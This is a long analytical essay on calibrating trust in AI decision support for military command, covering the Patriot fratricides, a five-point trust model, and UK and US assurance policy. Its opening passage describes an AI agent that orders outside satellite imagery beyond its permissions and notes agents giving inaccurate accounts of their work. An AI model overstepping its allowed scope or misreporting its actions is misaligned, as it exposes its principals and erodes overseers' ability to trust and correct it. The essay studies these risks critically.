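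Suppose a staff officer tells an agent like this to update a target folder. The folder lacks a recent picture of the valley, so the agent orders one from a commercial satellite company. The picture improves the folder, but the company now knows which valley the force is interested in. An officer who judged the agent only by the folder would trust it more than before, when she should trust it less.

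Balis and O'Neill's definition can cover this case if "performance" includes everything the agent does on the way to the result. The definition still doesn't need to refer to a motive, since a force can count how often an agent exceeds its permissions, just as it can count how often a classifier mistakes a drilling rig for a radar. But OpenAI's tests had missed some of the failures, so someone could reasonably have expected good behaviour because the model had passed them, and been wrong. The definition therefore explains what trust in such an agent is but gives little help in deciding when that trust is justified. Roff and Danks's thick trust could help, because a person who understood why an agent oversteps could foresee some of the situations in which it will.

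Inaccurate reports make this worse, because people use an agent's account of its work to decide how far to trust it next time. A force would need a record of that work that the agent can't write or alter, which is close to what Bryson recommends. The force could also block the agent's access to outside services, which would protect the target folder however much the staff trusted the agent.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Under mission command, subordinates must similarly overcome obstacles without exceeding their authority, but a lieutenant would probably realise without being told that she shouldn't reveal the valley to a private company.

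### What trust in a machine rests on

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how trust in machines grows and fades. One of them, Bonnie Muir, applied theories of trust between people to automatic systems. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to her 1987 work.

Muir and her colleague Neville Moray expected trust to develop in stages. Users would first find the machine predictable, then come to depend on it, and finally have faith in it beyond what they had seen it do. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their 1996 results suggested the opposite order. If faith does come first, a newly posted officer may begin by assuming that a program works because the army issued it, and only later learn what it gets wrong. The original experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, so they don't establish that this happens with soldiers, but the possibility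 is worth testing.

Lee and See group the grounds for trust under three headings:

| Ground | What it concerns | Evidence an officer might have about the radar program |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does and has done | Its record on trucks in similar country |
| Process | How the system works | Tests showing that it responds to antennas and not to tree cover |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | The developers' statement that they built it to find radar trucks in woodland |

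Purpose is the nearest equivalent of goodwill between people, but the intentions belong to the designers, so the machine needs none of its own.

People infer one ground for trust from another. An officer who has seen the program succeed for weeks will tend to assume that its method is sound, although it may have been recognising trees all along. Lee and See observe that trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. Opaque programs have this problem because users may have little except past performance to judge them by. Users may trust such a program too much while it succeeds, then abandon it after one conspicuous mistake.

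### How closely trust matches the system

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system's abilities. Suppose a program correctly identifies 90% of vehicles by day and 60% at dusk. An officer who expects about those rates is well calibrated. If she expects 78% and 72%, she trusts the program too little by day and too much at dusk. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because her trust changes too little with the program's ability.

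In an experiment described in Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines*, participants memorised images and later tried to pick them out from similar ones with an automated aid. They tended to trust very reliable aids too little and very unreliable ones too much.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions and times. An officer with high functional specificity might trust a program to find vehicles but not to tell radars from drilling rigs. With high temporal specificity, her trust would also change when fog came in or when the developers updated the software. She can adjust her trust to such changes only if somebody keeps testing the program. *Principles into Practice* points out that JSP 936, the British defence ministry's policy on AI, requires continuous assessment throughout a system's life.

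An invented example shows how useful specificity can be. An officer reviews 100 vehicles that a program has labelled either as radar trucks or as something else. Eighty are familiar, meaning that vehicles of their kind were in the program's training data, and the program labels 90% of them correctly. The other 20 are unfamiliar, and it labels only half of them correctly. On her own, the officer would label 75% of each group correctly.

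| What the officer does | Familiar cases right, of 80 | Unfamiliar cases right, of 20 | Total right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the program's label | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Never accepts it | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Accepts it only in familiar cases | 72 | 15 | 87 |

If she knew only the overall figures, 82% for the program and 75% for herself, she would sensibly accept every label. Her trust would match the program's average record, but she would make five more mistakes than if she knew when to rely on her own judgment.

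To get 87 right, however, she has to recognise which case is which. Each unfamiliar vehicle that she takes for a familiar one costs her 0.25 correct answers on average, the difference between 75% and 50%. Each familiar vehicle that she needlessly judges herself costs 0.15. Suppose she spots only half of the unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly suspects 16 of the familiar ones. She can then expect 87 − (10 × 0.25) − (16 × 0.15) = 82.1 correct answers, hardly more than if she had accepted everything. If she chose 20 vehicles at random to judge herself, she could expect only 80.6. (These figures assume that her sorting mistakes have nothing to do with which vehicles she or the program would get right.)

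Recognising a case that is unfamiliar to the program may be harder than it sounds, because the case can look ordinary to a person. For example, if a drone has a new camera, its picture of an ordinary truck may be unlike anything in the program's training pictures.

The best policy also depends on the mix of cases. If the force moves to a valley where 60 of every 100 vehicles are unfamiliar, the officer will judge 66 of every 100 correctly if she always accepts the program's answer, still 75 if she relies only on her own judgment, and 81 if she accepts the program's answer only for familiar vehicles. Always accepting, which worked reasonably well in the first valley, is now the worst of the three policies.

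### Measuring trust

Asking people is the simplest way to find out whether they trust a system. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a survey of US service members about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and whether there was regulatory oversight. The oversight result suggests that some control over AI may increase trust in it. Nearly 100 people each rated nine randomly assembled scenarios, producing more than 800 ratings, but they were a convenience sample and don't represent the US military. They were also rating imaginary systems, so their answers can't show what they would do with a real recommendation.

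Attitudes to automation can be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment whose participants first completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting participants noticed 53.4% of its failures and the less trusting only 18.7%. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot study, by contrast, participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often. The tasks were very different, so each result may hold in its own setting. An army that used a trust questionnaire to choose its reviewers could easily choose the wrong people.

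Forces can measure behaviour more directly by counting how often officers accept recommendations, but an acceptance rate doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. In the first valley, the program labels 82 of the 100 vehicles correctly. An officer who accepted exactly those 82 labels would have an acceptance rate of 82%, but so would an officer who accepted 82 labels at random, about 15 of them wrong. Counting overrides has the same weakness, because a commander can't tell whether frequent overrides reflect good judgement or stubbornness until she finds out what the vehicles were.

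An officer who agrees with a program's recommendation isn't always relying on it. She may have already identified the radar herself and would have made the same decision without the program. Researchers can distinguish agreement from reliance by recording her judgement before she sees the recommendation and checking whether she then changes it. In an exercise, instructors can also include vehicles whose identity they know and score each acceptance or override as right or wrong.

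According to Lee and See, attitude and behaviour diverge because trust is only one influence on whether people use a system. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the system on and people's confidence in their own ability also matter. An officer who thinks a program is right 80% of the time will still overrule it if she believes she is right 90% of the time. An officer with 86 seconds for each target may accept nearly everything a program recommends, however sceptical she is. Reducing her workload would probably change her decisions more than a course that made her more sceptical.

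### Confidence scores, explanations and training

Designers hope to improve calibration by showing users a confidence score for each classification. A score of 0.87 is informative if about 87 of every 100 vehicles with that score are radars. In the example of the 100 vehicles, scores of 0.9 for the familiar cases and 0.5 for the unfamiliar ones would show the officer which to check. If every vehicle scored 0.9, the scores wouldn't help her choose, and she might decide not to check any. A classifier can give high scores to things unlike anything in its training data, so the scores may be least reliable for the unfamiliar vehicles, where she needs them most.

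*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines calibration as the match between a system's perceived capability and its actual performance. By that standard, a good explanation corrects the user's estimate of the system's capability, sometimes by lowering it. Shaw and Nave's experiments can't show whether explanations help or harm, because their chatbot gave one with every answer.

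*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated a planning team that had both explanations and confidence ranges. In the scenario, an officer and an AI have an hour to plan a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. They must judge whether the likely harm to civilians, such as cutting a hospital's data links, is proportionate to the military advantage. The officer's trust starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the quality of the AI's explanations is set fairly high, at 0.75. The AI gains authority as trust and shared understanding grow, and loses it as uncertainty rises.

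For the first half hour, the simulated team improves. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight rules to reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way, and the AI loses it abruptly. The attack counts as proportionate for only 44% of the hour, so the team has to delay it. No officers took part, and the result follows from equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose. Still, it illustrates a plausible danger in tying a system's authority closely to people's trust in it, since both can then fall suddenly during an operation. The model also oddly makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so the attack becomes less valuable when trust falls. In reality, disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to a force whether or not its planners trust their software.

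Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment in which structured exercises helped people understand a robot they used for urban search and rescue, but didn't necessarily improve their teams' performance. Practice with quick feedback looks more promising, given how Shaw and Nave's participants responded to feedback combined with money, and armies can provide it in exercises even if they can't in war. The exercises would have to include unfamiliar cases, or officers would base their trust in the program on familiar ones, where it does best.

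### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery, a ground-based air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own.

According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the aircraft nearby. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

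The crew's trust was too general, meaning it lacked functional specificity. Patriot's ability to intercept ballistic missiles was poor evidence that it could tell an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. The crew also had reason to doubt any alarm, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misclassification would endanger many aircraft.

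Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft despite a new human check. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person made them ready. On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the unit had to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

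On this account, the new check worked as designed, since nothing fired until a person acted. The officer meant to keep the option of firing open, but his order removed the last obstacle to firing. More scepticism about Patriot's classifications might have made him wait, but he also needed to know how the launchers' status and the automatic mode worked together. In Lee and See's terms, he needed to understand the system's process as well as its performance.

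Balis and O'Neill take the second loss to show that putting a person on the loop is not foolproof, and they mention doubts about how quickly someone who only supervises a system can take over. The case is weaker evidence against human control in general, because a different check could have prevented the launch. If the unit had switched off automatic firing, the officer could have made the launchers ready and then decided separately whether to fire. But that second decision would have delayed the response to a real ballistic missile by seconds the unit might not have had.

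## The five points of trust in AI-assisted command

The Tornado's loss had several causes, and better software alone would have left the gaps in the Patriot crew's training and equipment in place. Balis and O'Neill likewise think that trust in AI has more than one object. They name five "trust points", at each of which a force needs an appropriate level of trust:

- deployment, meaning the purpose for which the force uses AI
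- data, meaning the information that goes into the system
- process, meaning how the system turns that information into results
- output, meaning the results themselves
- the organisational system, meaning the people, structures and rules around the AI

### What can go wrong at each point

Deployment comes first because a program may be unsuitable for a job however well it works. Before the general's staff let AI rank radar trucks, they should ask whether the task suits a program and what they will do if it fails. Balis and O'Neill add that society must tolerate the use, the organisation must permit it and individuals must be willing to work with the program. Suppliers and allies can also withhold support. In 2018 Google's employees forced the company to withdraw from a military contract. If an ally's government rejects AI-nominated targets, the general can't send that ally's aircraft after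 them. A force can also trust AI too little. NASA worried so much about system failure that it had large teams of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers and left much of their autonomy unused.

Data can be wrong because of hostility or neglect. An enemy who knows that a program reads social media can post false sightings of the radar, or so many sightings that the real one is lost among them. Balis and O'Neill worry most about open-source data, which nobody in the force controls. They also report that British defence struggles to classify, store and share its own data. The program may lack a recent photograph of the truck because it is on a secret network that the program can't reach, just as the military's records on the school in Minab were years out of date.

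Process trust covers the people who supply the program with data and receive its results, as well as the software. If two units pass on the same sighting of the truck and the program treats their reports as independent, it will present weak evidence as strong. Better image recognition will not fix this error.

Some outputs are harder to check than others, depending on what they describe. The staff can count their own fuel and send a drone to look for a truck, but neither a program nor a human analyst can reliably establish what the enemy intends. Balis and O'Neill therefore want more testing of outputs that rest on inference. They cite a report about a US Air Force targeting program that estimated its own success rate at 90% when the actual rate was closer to 25%. Commanders can also bias outputs by asking for new intelligence until some of it supports what they already believe. A chatbot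 makes this easier because it will keep answering however many times they rephrase a question.

Balis and O'Neill consider the organisational system the most difficult point, and arguably the most critical. For example, an analyst might notice the program labelling drilling rigs as radars. The developers work for a contractor and other headquarters use the same program, but nobody is responsible for telling any of them. The mistake then continues, even though each part of the system may deserve trust. A program's weakness may also lie outside its supervisor's expertise, in which case somebody elsewhere in the organisation has to correct for it.

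### The parachute packers

When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. The machines used no AI, but Balis and O'Neill, who heard the story from a retired French colonel, use it to illustrate "transitive trust", in which people trust a machine because they trust a person connected with it.

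One safe jump is weak evidence that the parachutes are safe. If one parachute in 100 were defective, the supervisor would still land safely 99 times out of 100. It would take about 300 jumps without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 was defective. The rule probably did more good by giving the supervisor a strong reason to keep the machine in order, and the soldiers could see that he had one.

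The developers of a targeting program have no such reason, since they will never be standing beside the truck, but they can give users knowledge. Balis and O'Neill report that British users of AI decision support have high confidence in it, partly because the algorithms are fairly simple and partly because the users belong to a small group who built the systems or know the people who did. In France, some units deal directly with AI suppliers. This kind of trust will weaken as more units receive software from people they have never met. It also doesn't prove that the software works, because a friendly and honest developer can still be wrong about how his program behaves in a wood.

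### Do the points multiply?

Balis and O'Neill call the five points "multiplicative", meaning that if trust in any one is zero, overall trust is zero. They give no scale for measuring trust at each point and no data to validate the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, invented here for illustration, five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59. Lowering only the score for data to 0.2 reduces the total to 0.13.

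This fits the sensible idea that good software can't make up for bad data. But it also fits a simpler rule, that overall trust equals the lowest of the five scores.

| Scores | Multiplied | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Data at 0.2, the rest at 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Data at 0.2, the rest at 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| All five at 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.7 |

The rules rank the last two rows differently. Multiplication gives a slightly higher score to a program with terrible data and perfect marks elsewhere than to one that is fairly good throughout. A general looking for a radar 300 metres from a clinic would surely prefer the second program. The result of multiplication also depends on how many points one counts. If someone split process trust into the software and the people around it, and scored each at 0.9, the first total would fall from 0.59 to 0.53 even though the system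 had not changed.

Multiplying makes the most sense if the scores are probabilities. Suppose each 0.9 is the chance that one part is sound. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all five are sound is 0.59. If they always fail together, it is 0.9, the same as the weakest-link answer. If no two fail together, it is 0.5. Real failures probably overlap somewhat, since an outdated record makes both the data and the output less reliable, so the true figure would often lie between 0.59 and 0.9.

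Balis and O'Neill also say that the points can vary as long as overall trust is positive. Taken literally, this would allow a force to use a program that scored 0.1 on every point, for a product of 0.00001, which is unlikely to be what they mean. A more practical rule would set a minimum for each point and forbid the use of any program that fell below one. The minimums would be higher for programs that rank targets than for those that forecast fuel needs. This rule would still exclude a system for one bad failure, but it wouldn't require multiplying scores.

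### Tying trust to evidence

Whichever rule a force adopts, it has a bigger problem if the scores record how people feel. Suppose a polished demonstration raises officers' trust in the radar program's output from 0.5 to 0.9. The multiplied total rises by 80%, but the program is as likely as before to mistake a drilling rig for a radar. Some of Balis and O'Neill's proposals are open to this objection. They suggest sharing positive stories from exercises and operations, and using AI in finance and human resources to make people familiar with it. But positive stories leave out the failures, and an officer learns nothing from a good experience with payroll software about whether a program can recognise radars.

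Balis and O'Neill can reply that they want only appropriate trust and warn against habits of "trust and forget". The reply is a good one if the force ties each point to evidence that could turn out badly. For the radar program, it might look like this:

| Trust point | Evidence | A finding that should stop the program's use |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Tests on this task in this kind of country, and a plan for working without the program | A unit is using it in villages after tests only in open country |
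| Data | Records of each item's source, date and later changes | Staff can't tell how old the no-strike list is |
| Process | Tests in new conditions and under attack | A cheap decoy regularly fools it |
| Output | Monitoring that compares its labels with what the vehicles turned out to be | Its error rate rises after an update |
| Organisational system | Incident reports, and a named officer with the power to withdraw the program | Reports reach nobody who can act on them |

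Unlike an ordinary test, a test under attack is meant to find out how easily an enemy can make the program fail. A team playing the enemy might put dummy antennas on farm trucks, jam the radio signal or plant false reports in the data. A program that is right 95% of the time on ordinary pictures may do very badly against a few decoys made of painted plywood.

No test before deployment can cover everything that happens later. Balis and O'Neill therefore discuss "continuing trustworthiness", citing Patrick Baker and colleagues at King's College London. The idea resembles continuing airworthiness, in which mechanics keep inspecting an aircraft, crews report its faults, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of the type. Software doesn't wear out as metal does, but it may get worse without any visible sign if the enemy repaints its trucks or the supplier changes the code. Balis and O'Neill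 mention programs that warn the operator when incoming data start to look different. Such a program could detect the change caused by a new camera, but probably not a decoy that looks just like an ordinary radar.

Monitoring also needs a steady supply of cases where the staff learn the true answer. Suppose the program normally mislabels 4% of vehicles, and new camouflage raises this to 10%. The staff learn the true identity of 50 vehicles a week and raise the alarm if five or more were mislabeled. If the errors are independent, they will get a false alarm in about one week out of 20 while the program is working normally. After it gets worse, they have a 57% chance of an alarm in any one week and an 81% chance within two weeks. But if they learn the identity of only five vehicles a week, they need ten weeks to check 50, which could easily be too late in a war.

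### Assurance in Britain and the United States

Assurance means having evidence to justify confidence that a system will be safe, lawful and effective in use. Britain's main policy on assuring military AI is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to every defence project that includes AI, including fuel forecasts and target rankings as well as weapons. It has sections on data collection and control, verification and validation, security, and suppliers. Preliminary guidance for staff includes assurance questions and a template for a "model card", a standard summary of what a model is for and how it performs.

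The policy combines the two standards that Balis and O'Neill tend to contrast. It is based on meaningful human control, and in the foreword the ministry also expects its ethical principles to "cultivate trust" in AI. The policy is less demanding about deployment. The ministry publishes no list of acceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but considers it much more likely that any given idea could succeed if the developers followed the rules. This offers little to anyone who doubts that AI should rank human targets at all.

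The ministry calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it came out. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. This is realistic, but it means the policy's existence doesn't show that any particular program complies with it. Money is one obstacle. "Responsible AI is not free," according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which record a request for budgets to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

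The ministry has made some progress since. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. These officers work inside the organisations whose AI they oversee, so they have useful knowledge but less independence than an outside inspector. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict they are. *Supporting Resources*, part of a teaching tool made with the government's defence laboratory, lists the toolkit for assessing ethical risk as unavailable to the public. The ministry has promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

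The United States has a more independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services still run their own tests, but the smaller office must scrutinise fewer of them or examine each less closely.

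The Pentagon also cut back its work on civilian harm, a less obvious source of evidence. In 2022 it had adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce such harm and respond to it better. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work or reversed it. They ended funding for a data platform that was on track to start in October 2025, stopped holding steering committee meetings and lost many specialist staff. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

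The proposed cuts did not cause all of this. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were mainly responsible for which actions. The inspector general warned that the department might fail to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy disagreed with the recommendation that he make a plan to ensure compliance, so it remained unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

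The inspector general's main finding concerns civilian protection, but it matters for AI because investigations of civilian harm are one of the few ways a force learns that a target was wrong. Without them, the monitoring described above has fewer known answers to check against. The Intercept notes that, on the day of the report, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) adds that the official count for 2025 leaves out anyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Even a complete count would help assess software only if investigators could link each death to records of how staff chose the target.

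AI has taken over some of the work of protecting civilians. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises Turse's reporting, says the civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that service members now use Maven and AskSage to assess the civilian environment. A program may well find schools on a map faster than a person can, but if Maven helps both to choose targets and to check for civilians nearby, one outdated record can cause errors in both steps, so the check offers much less protection than it seems to.

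The backlash may lead to a partial reversal of the cuts, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

### Pfaff's cognitive fit

Better testing would not answer some of a commander's questions. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether the truck carries a radar, has a right answer that more data can often help to find. A mystery, such as how best to respond to an enemy whose intentions are unclear, has no right answer that anyone can establish. The best plan available can still fail, and a plan that the software recommended for bad reasons can succeed, so an error rate alone cannot settle whether to trust a program that writes plans.

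Pfaff would instead judge whether the whole team of people and machines fits the situation it is working in. This "cognitive fit" has three parts:

- **Representational fit.** The system picks out the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without costing its users too much effort.
- **Inferential fit.** People and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the circumstances and don't rest on chance correlations.
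- **Adaptive fit.** Those explanations support timely decisions, and feedback leads the team to revise its view of the situation.

Suppose the AI explains that the radar truck moves most nights to avoid drones, and the truck then stays put for three nights. A staff with poor adaptive fit would note the location and order the strike. A staff with better adaptive fit would consider whether the truck had broken down, whether the enemy had swapped it for a decoy, or whether the explanation had been wrong from the start. Pfaff wants staffs to make this kind of assessment in every decision cycle and to watch for signs that their understanding no longer matches events.

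He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This depends on how much attention they lose. If a program makes 40 mistakes and reviewers catch three quarters of them, ten get through. A better program that makes 20 mistakes is more dangerous only if its reviewers relax so much that they catch fewer than half. This possibility is another reason to doubt a formula that multiplies separate scores, since improving a program's output could weaken the human process around it.

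Pfaff may class too many questions as mysteries rather than puzzles. He argues that reliability can't justify trust in a program's predictions, yet many predictions can later be checked, such as whether the enemy will cross a river within 48 hours. If a program gives a 70% chance to each of 100 such events, about 70 should happen, and a staff can test this in exercises before relying on the program. His approach is more useful for judging enemy intent and choosing between plans.

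Pfaff provides no measure of fit and no level at which a commander should stop using a system. A staff that likes its software could conclude after every cycle that it fits. He compares a successful team to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That may describe a force's chances in a long war, but it leaves out the people in the clinic, who could be killed by a single mistake.

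### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that people should work with opaque AI as handlers work with dogs. He thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Pet owners can't always predict what their animals will do, but they can tell when something is wrong, and tank commanders often develop a similar feel for their vehicles. The proposal's main attraction is that someone who knows how a program usually behaves might notice trouble that neither a test nor a staff discussion would reveal.

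Wood proposes that handlers join while the AI is still in training. They would learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. He compares two Labradors told to fetch. The hunting dog bolts after the object, while the guide dog first checks that its owner is safe, because they were trained differently. Similarly, a handler who knew that the radar program had learned from desert pictures would expect trouble in a wooded valley. During operations, officers would give the orders, but the handler would judge whether using the AI was lawful and safe, and could halt a strike. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and would have a say in any retraining.

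This would give the general a person to question when she can't question the software. It would also create a formal role based on the informal trust that British users have in developers they know. Wood points out that US policy on autonomous weapons calls for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology but doesn't explore how they are to get it. His proposal is one way. But it makes the handler responsible for what the AI does, and if superiors don't respect the handler's refusals, that responsibility is unfair and the handler becomes another moral crumple zone.

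Wood expects handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings", which would be valuable when there is no time for other checks. But Shaw and Nave's participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so a strong feeling isn't enough. Handlers should develop better instincts if they quickly learn when they were wrong, as they can during training. A force could test those instincts by recording handlers' hunches in exercises and comparing them with the correct answers.

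Wood calls his account a sketch, and he sees differences between dogs and machines. Networked AI, for example, can repeat the same mistake across many weapons at once, while a frightened dog makes only its own. This is a particular difficulty for decision support, because if dozens of headquarters use one program, each handler sees only a fraction of its behaviour, and they would need to pool their reports. A general-purpose language model poses a further problem, because the supplier has usually trained it before the military buys it. Handlers could still take part when the force adapts and tests the model, but they would have missed the original training, which Wood considers so important.

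Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. He suggests training handlers with an AI program that technicians then load into a vehicle, so that the handler can sacrifice the vehicle without losing the familiar program. In a headquarters, the attachment would probably be less dramatic and harder to notice. An officer who has spent a year training a program, and who will answer for its mistakes, has more motive than an independent tester to believe that it works.

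## Sharing decisions between commanders and AI

Even with a good handler for every program, a force has to settle which parts of a decision to give to AI. A decision has at least five parts: framing the problem, generating options, choosing one, carrying it out and, if circumstances change, stopping. People can do each part, AI can do it, or they can share it. For the radar truck, the possibilities might look like this:

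| Part | People | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The general decides that transport aircraft must be safe for ten days | A program infers her aim from earlier orders | She states the aim, and a program points out what she left unclear |
| Generating options | The staff write three plans | A program writes thirty | The staff write a plan of their own before they see the program's |
| Choosing | The general picks a plan | A program picks the plan with the highest score | A program removes plans that break her limits, and she picks from the rest |
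| Executing | A crew finds and attacks the truck | A loitering munition finds and attacks it | Software guides the crew to the truck |
| Stopping | The duty officer calls off the attack | The munition gives up when it loses the signal | Either the officer or the software can call it off |

A promise that a human will approve every strike covers only the choice and leaves open who does the other four parts.

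Mistakes in framing a problem are hard to repair later. Balis and O'Neill mention a World Health Organization model of the AIDS epidemic in Africa that counted people's total sexual contacts, although the number of different partners mattered more. Faster calculation wouldn't have fixed that mistake. In 2022 they thought AI was good at working within a frame but poor at setting one. Chatbots can now draft a plausible aim from a few notes, so AI's lack of ability is now a weaker reason to leave framing to commanders. A better reason is that commanders have the authority to set an operation's purpose and must answer for it.

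Letting either the officer or the software stop an attack prevents more bad attacks, but it also stops more good ones. Suppose each catches half of all bad attacks and wrongly calls off 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 75% of the bad attacks but also call off almost 10% of the good ones. That may be a sensible trade for a strike near a clinic, but it's a poor one for a ship under missile attack.

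Engineers have long divided work by listing what people do better and what machines do better, and a British concept note of 2018 made this its guiding principle for human-machine teams. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that such lists assume fixed strengths and weaknesses. Handing a task to a machine also changes the tasks that people keep, and often creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention in someone who only monitors the machine. The rows of the table therefore affect one another. For example, automating the options also automates some of the choice, because a general who can read three plans herself will probably rely on the program's ranking when there are thirty.

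### A smaller, flatter headquarters

Balis and O'Neill would redesign the headquarters around this division of work. They expect AI to take over much of the control function first. Today a commander learns the state of her units largely by asking for reports, whereas software could monitor them continuously and alert her to changes. It could also draw up, compare and test courses of action before she commits her forces. The commander would concentrate on framing the problem, keeping a diverse team working toward the same purpose and judging whether the software's results make sense.

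Such a headquarters would need fewer people and layers. In a traditional hierarchy, each layer checks and authorises information before passing it on, and companies have found that flatter structures suit AI better. Balis and O'Neill also doubt that planning (J-5) and current operations (J-3) can remain separate as decision-making speeds up. Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters once replaced the numbered branches with four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) but later returned to the numbered branches. In a 2021 exercise with AI decision support, it was initially organised for high-intensity war and had to adapt to work with civilian agencies.

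One proposal is that planners start by assuming AI will do a task, and add people only where law, policy or ethics requires them or where they do it better. This would expose a lot of pointless work, but it would also mean that people have to justify every human role in advance. If nobody can explain why an analyst should look at old photographs, that job is cut, and the reason for it may become obvious only after a strike on a school. Layers of review are slow, but each gives someone another chance to notice a mistake.

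Balis and O'Neill don't expect headquarters to shrink as far as the technology would allow. Enemies attack headquarters, so forces need spare people and ways of working without AI. Planning may also become continuous, which would create more work for staff, who need rest, and for front-line units, which would have to respond to more frequent orders. Mission command could suffer because a general who can see what every platoon is doing will be tempted to direct it.

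This design keeps a good deal of meaningful human control, even though its authors criticize the concept. The commander sets the frame, can challenge the results and can fall back on older methods. How much control she keeps in practice depends on whether the smaller staff has time to help her challenge the results.

### SYNTHComm and earlier human choices

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. In the middle, it carries out limited tasks under supervision. At the highest, it directs its own actions in complex surroundings, and people influence it mainly through tests and limits set beforehand. Commanders would adjust the level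 to the mission and its risks. The model requires human approval at defined points of escalation, outputs that people can understand, and a log they can audit.

This version, published in April, openly keeps a human in the loop. A month later the pair went further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. Like Balis and O'Neill, they think people have little influence if they only approve the final strike, because that comes too late, but requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would therefore build the human choices into the software before it starts, by translating the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weightings.

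Their mathematical sketch sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. Slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, while fast ones are reactions to local events. If A(f) is how strongly the system would express behaviour of frequency f by itself, and W(f) is the weight that people give it, then in the simplest reading the result is

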